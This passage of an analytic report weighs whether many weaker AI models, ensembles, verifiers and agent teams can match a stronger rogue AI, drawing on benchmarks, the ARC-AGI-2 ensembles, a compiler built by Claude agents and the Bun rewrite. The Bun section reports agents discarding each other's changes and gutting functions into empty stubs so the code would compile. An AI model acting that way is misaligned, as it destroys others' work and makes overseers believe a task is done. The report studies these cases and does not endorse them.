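Selection cannot reduce the first term. The second term falls exponentially with more comparisons per pair, however small σ is, but a smaller σ requires many more comparisons. With eight attempts and no critics, getting the second term below 1% takes 29 comparisons per pair if σ is 0.4, 439 if it is 0.1 and 2,739 if it is 0.04. The bound is conservative, so fewer comparisons may be enough. For a task with several steps, the overall chance of failure is at most the sum of the chances of failure at each step.

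In the experiment, however, repeating comparisons soon stopped helping. Using comparisons alone, the system solved 75.5% of the bugs with one comparison per pair, 76.2% with three and 75.9% with fifteen. The bound assumes that, for every pair of a right and a wrong patch, the comparator is more likely to pick the right one. A real model probably favors the wrong patch in some pairs, and repeating those comparisons makes the wrong choice more certain, just as adding jurors does when each juror is usually wrong.

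The information available to the judge matters more than the number of comparisons it makes. Sunkaraneni and colleagues used another model, Qwen3.6-27B, as the judge. When they gave it only the bug report and the patches, σ was only 0.04. When they also gave it access to the rest of the project's code, σ rose to 0.09, and the share of the possible gain recovered rose from 24% to 40%. This fits their theoretical point that attempts alone contain no information about which of them is right.

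#### Eight attempts against one by a better model

The same study ran three other models on the 500 bugs, with eight attempts each and a simpler selector that used only comparisons.

| Model | One attempt | Eight attempts, one selected | At least one of eight correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 75.7% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 61.0% | 74.8% |
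| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 67.1% | 76.6% |

Eight attempts with selection roughly made up for the deficit of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the weakest model in the table. It scored 67.1%, slightly above a single attempt by Qwen3.6-27B and slightly below one by GPT-5.4 nano. Gemma-4-31B was slightly better in a single attempt but reached only 61.0% with eight attempts, because the selector often failed to find its correct patches. Choosing the patch most similar to the others raised Gemma's score to 62.6%, still below a single attempt by either of the top two models.

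The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 14.6 points with one attempt to 4.4 points in coverage over eight attempts. If defenders could reliably recognise a correct patch, it would hardly matter which of these models they used.

GPT-5.4 nano's eight attempts cost about $0.90 per bug, and comparing each pair of patches three times added $0.20. Moving from 68% to 76% therefore cost about $1.10 per bug, roughly ten times as much as a single attempt. Judging cost little compared with writing the patches because writing a patch involves reading a lot of code. On maths problems, by contrast, judging used 98% of all the tokens.

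Selection worked best on those maths problems. On the harder part of MATH, a small model called Qwen2.5-3B was right 48.8% of the time with one attempt and 71.2% when a judge selected from eight attempts. Perfect selection would have reached 75.0%. But the judge was Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller, newer model. If it could solve many of the problems itself, part of the improvement came from its own ability rather than from repeated attempts.

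### Wrong answers that pass the check

A verifier can reject a right answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). False negatives are common in software tests. Brown and colleagues ran the tests for 122 programming-contest problems on solutions known to be correct, and for 35 of the problems, some correct solutions failed. False negatives waste attempts, but more attempts can make up for them as long as some correct solutions pass.

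More attempts can't make up for false positives. Suppose that a model is right with probability p on each attempt, that the verifier accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, and that the model keeps trying until the verifier accepts something. The accepted answer is right with probability

p·t / ( p·t + (1−p)·f )

This formula doesn't include the number of attempts. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, 69% of the accepted answers are right, whether the model makes a hundred attempts or a million. A stronger model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt, without a verifier, is still more accurate. To match it, the weak model would need a verifier that accepts fewer than 2.8% of wrong answers. A model that is right only 1% of the time would need one that accepts fewer than 0.25%.

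The verifier multiplies the odds of being right by t/f. If the stronger model uses the same verifier, and the verifier has the same error rates on its answers, the stronger model's odds go up by the same factor, so it keeps its lead. In the example, its chance of being right would rise from 80% to almost 99%. A verifier therefore closes the gap only if the weaker side has it and the stronger side doesn't, or if both end up so close to 100% that the difference no longer matters.

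In practice, p differs from problem to problem, and the harm is worst on the hardest ones. If a problem is a blind spot, meaning the model never solves it, any answer the verifier accepts is wrong. Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, the verifier has a 92% chance of accepting at least one of 250 wrong attempts. Someone who used 250 attempts to fix such a security flaw would probably end up with a patch that looks fine but doesn't work, which could be worse than knowing that no patch had been found.

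Language models can be very lenient verifiers. Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-27B, when checking patches, accepted 94% of the correct ones but also 96% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that a patch was correct. Qwen3-1.7B was more selective when checking answers to the harder MATH problems, accepting 94% of the right ones and only 31% of the wrong ones. By the formula, one such check would raise a model's accuracy from 49% to about 74%.

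Two simpler tasks in the same study show that the benefit of repeated attempts depends heavily on how the answers are checked. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, an ordinary program can check whether a plan works. Trying five plans and keeping one that passed raised the success rate from 59.5% to 99.0%. Model judges did equally well but used six times as many tokens. In CommonGen, where the model has to write a sentence containing a set of required words, the model judges tended to pick sentences that left out some of the words, so selection lowered the success rate from 80.5% to 73.0%.

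#### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Checking only the final answer also makes a weak model's coverage look better than it is. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve geometry problems with numerical answers and tested it on 441 problems, most of which a specialised geometry program had failed to solve. A single attempt was right 24.2% of the time, and at least one of 16 attempts was right on 68.9% of the problems. Their main selection method, a vote weighted by a verifier's scores, chose the right answer on 38.0%, recovering less than a third of the possible gain. It did especially badly when the right answer appeared only once or twice among the 16.

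For each of 195 problems that the model had answered correctly at least once, GPT-5.4 then checked the reasoning behind one correct answer, without being told which answers were correct. It rated the reasoning sound in 12 cases, faulty in 181 and uncertain in 2. A second model agreed with GPT-5.4 in 33 of 34 cases, and human reviewers agreed in all 20 they looked at, which makes it less likely that GPT-5.4 was simply too strict.

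By contrast, Brown and colleagues read 105 of the small Llama model's solutions to grade-school maths problems that reached the correct answer, and found that more than 90% were soundly reasoned. The geometry problems were much harder for the model that attempted them, and a numerical answer can be right by luck or because two errors cancel. Most of the coverage on those problems is probably weak evidence of whether the model could produce a valid solution. If defenders need the reasoning, such as an explanation of how an attacker got in, the real ceiling may be far below 68.9%.

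### Combining weak verifiers

If a single model is a poor judge of answers, several different ones may judge better together. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* with a system called Weaver. Llama 3.3 70B wrote many answers to each question. To score them, the researchers drew on a collection of 33 reward models and model judges, none with more than 72 billion parameters.

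Averaging the scores works poorly because the verifiers differ so much in quality. When each verifier was used alone, the best and worst led to success rates up to 37.5 points apart. Giving more weight to the better verifiers gained up to 11.2 points over a plain average, but identifying them required knowing the right answers in advance.

Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy mainly from how often the verifiers agree. As a simplified example, suppose that half of the answers are right and that three verifiers make independent mistakes. If A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 66%, and B and C 62%, then the only accuracies that fit, assuming all three do better than chance, are 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C. Weaver does something similar with many verifiers. It also uses a few questions with known answers (1% of the set) to estimate how often the model is right, and it drops the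 verifiers that look least reliable.

The method's weakness is that it assumes verifiers make mistakes independently. Two verifiers that are wrong about the same answers often agree with each other, so the method overrates both. The study of 71 models mentioned earlier found that language models share many of their errors, so the estimated weights are probably somewhat off.

Weaver averaged 87.7% across several reasoning and maths tasks, while o3-mini, a model OpenAI trained specifically for reasoning, averaged 86.7%. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without that training, averaged 69.0%. Elsewhere the paper gives 88.2% for o3-mini and 73.9% for GPT-4o, so Weaver and o3-mini are best considered equal.

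This comes close to what defenders would want, because a collection of ordinary models matched a single model from the next generation. Doing so took a great many model runs per question, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a tiny verifier, with 400 million parameters, to imitate the collection. The verifier kept 98.7% of the accuracy and cut the computing used for checking by up to 99.97%.

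Matching o3-mini was still fairly easy. The ordinary models already got most of the questions right, so the correct answer was usually among their attempts and the verifiers only had to pick it out. Also, o3-mini was a small model that answered each question once. If its users had sampled many answers and run them through the same verifiers, it would probably have outperformed the ordinary models again.

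## Ensembles of different models

A different model might solve problems that one model can't solve however often it tries. Suppose that model A always solves 60 problems out of 100 and never solves the other 40, and that a weaker model B always solves 40. If B's successes are independent of A's, about 16 of them are on problems that A can't solve, so the two together solve about 76. If B only solves problems that A also solves, adding it doesn't increase the total. An ensemble's gain depends on how much its members' failures overlap and on whether anyone can tell which of their answers is right.

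### Three models in one search

Much of the evidence comes from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The solver may give two answers. Each puzzle has been solved by at least two people.

Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1-0528 worked together on the 120 public puzzles. In each step, one model writes a program meant to carry out the rule, and the system scores the program by how many example pairs it gets right. The system then chooses whether to start a new program or improve an old one, and which model to use.

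To make these choices, the search keeps a probability distribution over scores for each option, draws one score from each distribution and takes the option with the highest draw. It most often picks options that have done well, but it still sometimes picks ones it has rarely tried. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of search with single models on programming and machine-learning tasks. With enough attempts, it generally did better than repeated independent sampling, but it needs a reliable way to score unfinished work.

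With up to 250 model calls per puzzle, o4-mini found a correct program for 23% of the puzzles by repeated sampling and 27.5% with the new search. The three models together solved just over 30%. Adding the other two models gained about four puzzles out of 120, slightly fewer than the new search had gained. In at least one case, DeepSeek's model corrected a wrong program by o4-mini, solving a puzzle that none of the models could solve alone.

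These percentages measure coverage, which counts a puzzle as solved if any of the system's attempts is correct. When Sakana AI used a simple rule to pick two final answers per puzzle, the three-model system scored only 19.2%. A program can reproduce all the examples and still produce the wrong output for the new grid, so the scores that guided the search were not enough to identify the right answer.

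### Johan Land's ensemble

Johan Land, an independent researcher, got a much larger gain from an ensemble a few months later. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that makes up to 29 attempts at each puzzle. The system reads the grids as text in eight attempts, looks at a picture of them in ten, and writes a program in eleven. If the early attempts agree, it stops to save money.

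Otherwise, three judges separately read the reasoning behind every attempt in one long prompt, and each names the two answers most likely to be right. A judge can also construct a new answer from parts of several attempts. Each judge's first choice gets two points and its second gets one, and the two grids with the most points become the final answers.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, lists the system as a cross-model ensemble, but GPT-5.2 makes 21 of its 29 attempts and serves as all three judges. Gemini 3 makes seven attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 makes one.

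The table compares the ensemble with its members and with systems released soon afterwards. All but one of the members' scores come from the leaderboard that Land reproduces. Land's paper lists Gemini 3 Pro at 54.0%, but that score belongs to a system that another company, Poetiq, built around the model. Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31.1%, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, a DeepLearning.AI article.

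| System | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Land's ensemble | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2% | $3.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | $0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, upgraded | 84.6% | – |

The ensemble scored 20 points higher than its best member, at about 20 times the cost. Chance could easily move a score on 120 puzzles by 4 points, but not by 20. Failed calls to OpenAI's servers probably inflated the cost, since the same system cost $19.69 per puzzle on the public set, where it scored 76.1%.

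### How long the lead lasted

The foundation behind the benchmark announced the ensemble's score on 3 February 2026. Nine days later, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reported 84.6% for an upgraded version of the company's most intensive reasoning mode. Land had submitted the ensemble on 15 December, so it was ahead of the best single-company system for at most about two months.

Deep Think may also have used a lot of compute, since an earlier version cost $77.16 per puzzle and scored only 45.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a clearer example of a better model replacing an ensemble, because it scored 4 points higher than Land's system at a fortieth of the cost.

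The ensemble's 20-point gain was smaller than the gain from a single model update. Claude improved by 32 points from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and Gemini improved by 46 from 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro, so the ensemble's gain was between two fifths and two thirds as large. The ensemble of late-2025 models roughly equaled Opus 4.6 but cost 11 times as much. Land expects that newer models would make the ensemble better too, but that its lead over its best member would shrink.

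### Where the 20 points came from

Land published the full results for the public puzzles. Some puzzles have more than one test grid, so there were 167 grids to solve. At least one attempt was right on 144 of them (86%). Submitting the two most common answers would have solved 120 (72%). The judges chose correctly on 127 and solved one more by combining several wrong attempts, for a total of 128 (77%).

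If the public puzzles are about as hard as the others, as they were meant to be, most of the gain over GPT-5.2 alone came from making many attempts and counting votes. The judges added a few points, and perfect judges would have added about ten more.

It is less clear how much the ensemble gained from including models from different companies. Land never ran it without Gemini or Claude, because a full run costs about $2,400. Using different formats clearly helped. Of the 130 grids on which the system made all 29 attempts, six were solved only from pictures, seven only by programs and two only from text. In one puzzle about magnifying a small part of the grid, seven of the ten picture attempts succeeded and none of the eleven programs did.

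Claude worked only from text, so at most two of those 130 grids were solved by Claude alone. Land also tried Claude with pictures and programs, but dropped those attempts because they mostly solved puzzles that GPT and Gemini could already solve. Models from all three companies did worse as a panel of judges than three copies of GPT-5.2 did. GPT-5.2 alone, working in all three formats, would quite possibly have achieved most of the improvement.

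### Models that make the same mistakes

Different models often made the same mistake. On one of Land's puzzles, 12 attempts gave one wrong answer, 8 gave another, and only one attempt was right, though the judges found it. On another, all the early attempts used a colour key as it had worked in the examples, but in this puzzle the key was reversed. Because their answers matched, the system stopped early and submitted the wrong answer.

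Different models often give the same wrong answer on multiple-choice tests. Kim and colleagues also compared 349 models on about 12,000 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more mistakes. Accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they had neither in common. In the 71-model data, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both missed. According to Kim and colleagues' regression, this rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the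 models improve. Its measure adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the probability each model gives each option.

Some of this trend may come from the questions. Those that good models still miss probably include trick questions and questions with a wrong answer key, and good models would naturally give the same answers to those. But when every model gets a valid question wrong, the reason hardly matters for an ensemble.

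Two models sold under different names may also be almost the same. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although neither company had announced a connection between the models. Defenders who wanted a varied ensemble would have to measure the overlap in errors themselves.

In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. These questions had ten options, so if the models had guessed independently, at least one would have been right about 98% of the time. Something must have been pulling the models towards wrong answers. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others 36 of them did.

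Those were older models, but newer models also share errors. In the 2026 test of 15 models on Colombian law, the majority vote did worse than the best model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Shared mistakes also make it harder for one model to judge another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model gave weaker models too much credit because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them. It gave stronger models too little credit because it marked them wrong on questions that only they had answered correctly.

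### Mixing models or sampling the best one

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) suggested that combining weaker models could be an inexpensive way to outperform a stronger one. Its system arranges several models in layers, and each model reads all the answers from the previous layer before writing its own. Using only open-source models, the system scored 65.1% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, then one of the best models.

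In AlpacaEval, a language model judges which of two answers is better. A system that merges many drafts into one thorough answer may do well on this test without being able to solve harder problems, so the result is weak evidence that the open models had caught up.

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) tested the simpler approach of merging several answers from the single best model. This did better than mixing different models on many benchmarks, especially when the mixed models differed in quality. Adding a weaker model makes the drafts more varied but lowers their average quality, and the drop in quality often had the larger effect. The paper also identifies situations where mixing can help, but its results suggest that an ensemble should rely mainly on its best model, as Land's system did with GPT-5.2.

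### The case for diverse groups

Daniel Singer, who defended Hong and Page's work on diverse problem solvers against Thompson's criticism, thinks AI developers rely too much on single models. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that groups of AI systems that reason in different ways are more likely to make major discoveries than one superintelligent system is.

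The argument for combining different models is based on how science works. A varied group explores more possible solutions than any one member would, and it can include both cautious and adventurous researchers, traits that are hard for one person to combine. It also keeps unpopular ideas alive. Most doctors used to blame stomach ulcers on acid, and a 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, but a few researchers kept looking and published decisive evidence for bacteria in 1984. None of these benefits requires the researchers to be human, and AI systems would avoid much of the friction that disagreement causes among people.

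On the question of quantity against quality, the best argument for ensembles of different models is that their members may have different blind spots. Hard problems have many approaches that look promising but fail, and nobody knows beforehand which ones they are. Any single system will pursue some of them, and asking it to criticise its own work doesn't help much because the critic has the same gaps in its training. A system with different training might avoid those approaches, even if it is worse on average. If so, a weaker model could help even a much better one.

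Singer and Garzino Demo would not consider most current systems diverse enough. Many large models are a "mixture of experts", which sends each piece of text through only some parts of one network, but those parts are all trained together. Randomness and different instructions can add some variety, but Singer and Garzino Demo argue that the deepest differences come from different training data or a different kind of architecture. The high error correlations that Kim and colleagues measured may therefore be weak evidence about a group deliberately made diverse. Such a group would still need members good enough to be worth including, and nobody in these experiments built one.

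The ARC-AGI-2 results partly support ensembles of different models. A weak model sometimes solved puzzles that stronger ones could not, and the judges sometimes recognised a lone correct answer. But much of the useful variety came from showing one model the same puzzle in different formats, which is much cheaper than training a different model. When Land told the models in detail how to reason, their attempts became more alike and they did worse on the hardest puzzles.

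A group also has to recognise when its minority is right. On 17 of the 167 grids, at least one attempt was correct and Land's judges rejected it. In one of these puzzles, water flows downwards in all the examples, and the new grid adds walls that block it. Most attempts ignored the walls, and a judge discarded the few that didn't as outliers. Scientists can settle such disagreements by experiment, although this took 30 years in the case of ulcers.

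The argument shows why a group might beat its own best member, but the strongest system here would be the rogue AI, which is not in the defenders' group. Hong and Page's theorem has the same limitation. The rogue AI could also form its own group, perhaps including the same weaker models.

### A commercial ensemble

Companies now sell ensembles as a substitute for the best single model. Sakana AI's Fugu sends parts of a task to other companies' models and returns one answer. When it launched Fugu in June 2026, Sakana AI claimed in *Sakana Fugu* that the larger version, Fugu Ultra, performs about as well as Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, two of Anthropic's strongest models at the time.

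The Decoder attributes the benchmark results behind this claim to Sakana AI itself. Build Fast with AI, a website that reviews AI tools, puts Fugu Ultra 6.6 points behind Fable 5 and says that export controls prevent Fugu from including Fable 5 in its ensemble. If so, Fugu is in almost the same position as the defenders, with several good models but not the best one. A website's review is weak evidence of a gap that large, but Sakana's own figures are no better evidence that the gap has closed.

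Sakana AI's earlier figures, for a test version in April, allow a comparison with models that were probably members of the ensemble.

| Test | Best single model | Fugu Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 94.4% (Gemini 3.1) | 95.1% |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 92.4% (Opus 4.6) | 93.2% |
| Larger software tasks (SWE-bench Pro) | 53.4% (Opus 4.6) | 54.2% |

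In this table, from Sakana AI's announcement of the *Sakana Fugu* test version, the ensemble leads by less than one point in every comparison. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the lead there is one or two questions. Someone who used Gemini for science and Claude for programming would have done almost as well.

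## Teams of agents that share out one task

The members of a team can do different parts of one job, unlike the members of an ensemble, which all attempt the same problem. The teams studied here consist of agents, which are language models that take many steps, such as running commands, searching the web or editing files, and use the result of each step to choose the next.

### Which tasks split

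Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six sets of tasks and four kinds of team, usually with three working agents:

- Independent agents have no contact, and the system strings their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote.
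- A centralised team has a coordinator that hands out work and checks what comes back.
- The agents in a decentralised team debate with one another for several rounds.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its agents can also message each other.

Teams and single agents had the same total budget, so each team member had a smaller budget than a single agent. The table shows the average share of tasks that teams and single agents completed.

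| Tasks | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read the regulatory news while a second goes through company filings and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. The centralised team did best on this task, with a relative gain of 81% over the single agent.

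In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, puts the stone in place and crafts the wall. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, another check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third craft the wall. The messages between them used up budget that the single agent spent on the task. Independent agents did worst, scoring 70% lower than the single agent.

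### What a coordinator adds

The study reports that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. These figures use the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more tasks fail. Across all six task sets, single agents failed 53% of the time and independent agents 63%, or 1.2 times as often. Teams with a coordinator failed about as often as single agents.

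A coordinator catches some mistakes. Single agents overlooked facts they had already established at rates between 16% and 25%, compared with 24% for independent agents and 8% for centralised teams. But checking takes time. A single agent needed about 7 turns per task, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows roughly as the team's size to the power 1.7, so doubling a team's size more than triples the turns. When they varied the number of agents from one to nine, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

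### When one agent is good enough

Kim, Gu and colleagues also conclude that a team adds little once a single agent completes more than about 45% of the tasks. In 15 of 16 cases on the bug-fixing and command-line tasks, this rule correctly predicted whether a team would help.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. The statistical term for this effect, which combines the single agent's score with the number of agents, was no longer significant after correcting for the relatedness of results on the same task set (p = 0.105). The paper presents a different term's result as robust, but that result shows only that systems do better on tasks where single agents do well. Each of the 16 cases also used just 20 tasks, so chance alone would produce some of the pattern, because the best of four teams can more easily beat an agent that was unlucky on those tasks than one that was lucky.

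### A weaker team against a stronger agent

The bug-fixing results allow a rough comparison between teams of a weaker model and a single stronger one.

| Model | One agent | Four kinds of team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 5% | 25–35% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40% | 30–50% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 55–70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15% | 25–40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 35–45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 45–60% |

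The best teams of GPT-5 nano agents solved almost as many bugs as a single agent using GPT-5 mini, the next model up, but only about half as many as GPT-5. Results for Gemini 2.0 Flash were similar. Each result is based on only 20 bugs and could be off by about 20 percentage points, so only the largest differences are meaningful.

The comparison gave both sides the same number of tokens, not the same budget. A small model's tokens cost much less, so with equal budgets the weaker side could have run many more agents. But more agents of the same model might not help much. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that a team with specialised roles did no better than one agent when both made the same number of model calls. Even with two to three times the computing, the team only tied with the single agent, at 73.9% each.

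*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) is more favourable to teams. It uses Qwen3.8-27B on 12 tasks to compare a team's result with the best result from the same number of agents working separately. The team's advantage grew as its size increased to ten agents, although a single team was not a safe choice on every task. Beyond the best size, starting another team worked better than enlarging the first. Someone with 100 agents might therefore run ten teams of ten and keep the best result. This combines division of labour with search, and again requires a way to recognise the best result.

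Defenders who have a few good models and many weak ones could also combine them in mixed teams. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that centralised teams of mixed models scored 12.6 points lower on average on web research than teams of the stronger model. For all three companies' models, strong workers under a weak coordinator did slightly better than weak workers under a strong one, so the better models may be more useful as workers.

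### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Larger teams can work on engineering projects for days or weeks. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile Linux for three types of processor.

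The team had no coordinator. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system made the second choose another. Compiler test suites contain many separate tests, so each agent could pick a different failing one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different open-source program and tried to get it to compile.

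The agents got stuck on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because compiling it was effectively one huge test. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so they achieved little more than one agent would have.

Carlini helped the agents make progress again with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, and further runs could narrow it down. This let agents work on different files at the same time. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, so finding those took another round of tests.

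Earlier Claude models had failed at this project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. This suggests that the better model was essential, but Carlini doesn't mention whether the earlier models also worked in teams of 16, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effect of model quality from the effect of the number of agents.

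The compiler's quality was uneven. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM, likened the code to a "competent textbook implementation" in a review quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Even with every optimisation turned on, the compiler produced less efficient programs than GCC did with none.

### Sixty-four agents and Bun

Bun is a popular program for running JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the language Zig and wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May, for about $165,000. He ran about 50 workflows, with up to 64 agents working at once. Each workflow repeated a cycle in which one agent wrote code, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections.

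The old program was already divided into 1,448 files, which agents could translate separately by following a shared guide. Bun's tests, which contain more than a million individual checks, are written in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and the Rust version. The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which Sumner's workflow divided among the 64 agents as further tasks.

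Most of the early trouble came from agents interfering with each other's work. Within two minutes, some had run version-control commands that hid or discarded the others' changes. A separate copy of the project for each agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies. Later, when told to make the code compile, agents replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones. He fixed this by giving the reviewing agents a stricter rule.

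The tests made a million checks, and the finished version passed them all on all six platforms, but it still introduced 19 known regressions, features that had worked before and now didn't. In one, the translated code looked the same as the original, but Rust left out a necessary operation in released versions.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. If all 64 agents worked around the clock, they put in about 17,000 hours, compared with roughly 6,000 for the engineers, so about three agent-hours replaced one engineer-hour. This ratio is very rough, since the engineers' year is a guess by someone who works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun. Willison (2026) confirmed that Anthropic's coding tool was already using the new version. Sumner reports no attempt with an earlier model, so the project doesn't show whether more copies of a weaker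 model could have done the same work.

### The part that nobody can share

Both projects depended on one person finding a way to divide the work. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the agents' working environment, and Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows and correcting them. If work like this, which is not shared among the agents, makes up 10% of a job, then by Amdahl's law 16 agents finish the job 6.4 times as fast as one agent, and 64 agents finish it 8.8 times as fast. Adding more agents can never make it more than ten times as fast.

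Coordination lowers the limit further. Suppose that every agent adds coordination work equal to 0.1% of the whole job. As a share of the time one agent would need without that extra work, N agents then take

0.1 + 0.9/N + 0.001·N

The fastest team has 30 agents and works about six times as fast as one agent. A team of 100 is less than five times as fast, and a team of 900 takes as long as a single agent.

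The software engineer Fred Brooks observed the same thing among people in 1975, when he wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training, and the number of pairs who might have to talk rises from 120 in a team of 16 to 2,016 in a team of 64. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looked for a similar effect in agents that build web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight and more in larger teams.

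Carlini and Sumner avoided much of the direct conversation between agents by having them communicate mainly through shared files. Agents still had to catch up on earlier work, because each session of the compiler project started with an agent that knew nothing about that work and had to read the notes first.

The tenfold limit applies to a single job of fixed size. Defenders who need to check thousands of separate programs for flaws can give each agent its own program, and the part of the work that can't be shared may then be very small.

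Amdahl's law also assumes that somebody can do the undivided part. If that part requires a skill none of the agents has, no number of them can finish the job. Carlini's agents had this problem with a small piece of code that starts Linux on ordinary PC processors. Linux allows 32 kilobytes for it, but the smallest version their compiler could produce took more than 60. The agents used GCC for that part, as they had used it to find bugs in the kernel. Defenders facing a new problem would often have no existing solution to use.

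## Bug bounty crowds and elite security researchers

A bug bounty is a reward that a company or software project pays to outsiders who report security flaws in its products. Platforms such as HackerOne run bounty programmes for many organisations. Usually anyone may take part, and only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. Many people of very different ability therefore search for flaws, and the owner's staff decide which reports are real.

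Eric Raymond, a programmer and open-source advocate, argued for such crowds with the line "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He reasoned that a flaw nearly everyone misses will be obvious to someone, so a large enough crowd will find every flaw. If he is right, many weaker searchers can replace one brilliant searcher, at least for finding flaws.

### Why newcomers keep finding bugs

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) analysed the rewards that 35 public programmes on HackerOne had paid since late 2013. The number of bugs found grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a programme with ten times as many researchers uncovered about 12.6 times as many bugs.

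An individual researcher's chance of finding a k-th bug in the same programme fell as k^(−1.85), so a tenth bug was about 1.4% as likely as a first. Total rewards rose with the number of bugs, but too slowly to make up for this, and a researcher's expected payoff fell as k^(−0.45). Across all programmes, a tenth bug was about 9% as likely as a first, so researchers did better by moving to other programmes.

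The explanation comes from an earlier theory by Brady and others. Each person's skills and habits lead them to try things that others would not. Once they have found the flaws that their approach reveals, further searching finds little, but a newcomer with a different approach can still find more. Maillart and colleagues therefore advise programmes to recruit new people rather than try to keep those who have already done well.

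Crowds also find bugs quickly. Most programmes get a burst of discoveries within weeks of launch, after which the discovery rate falls roughly as t^(−0.4). By week ten, the rate is about 40% of its first-week level.

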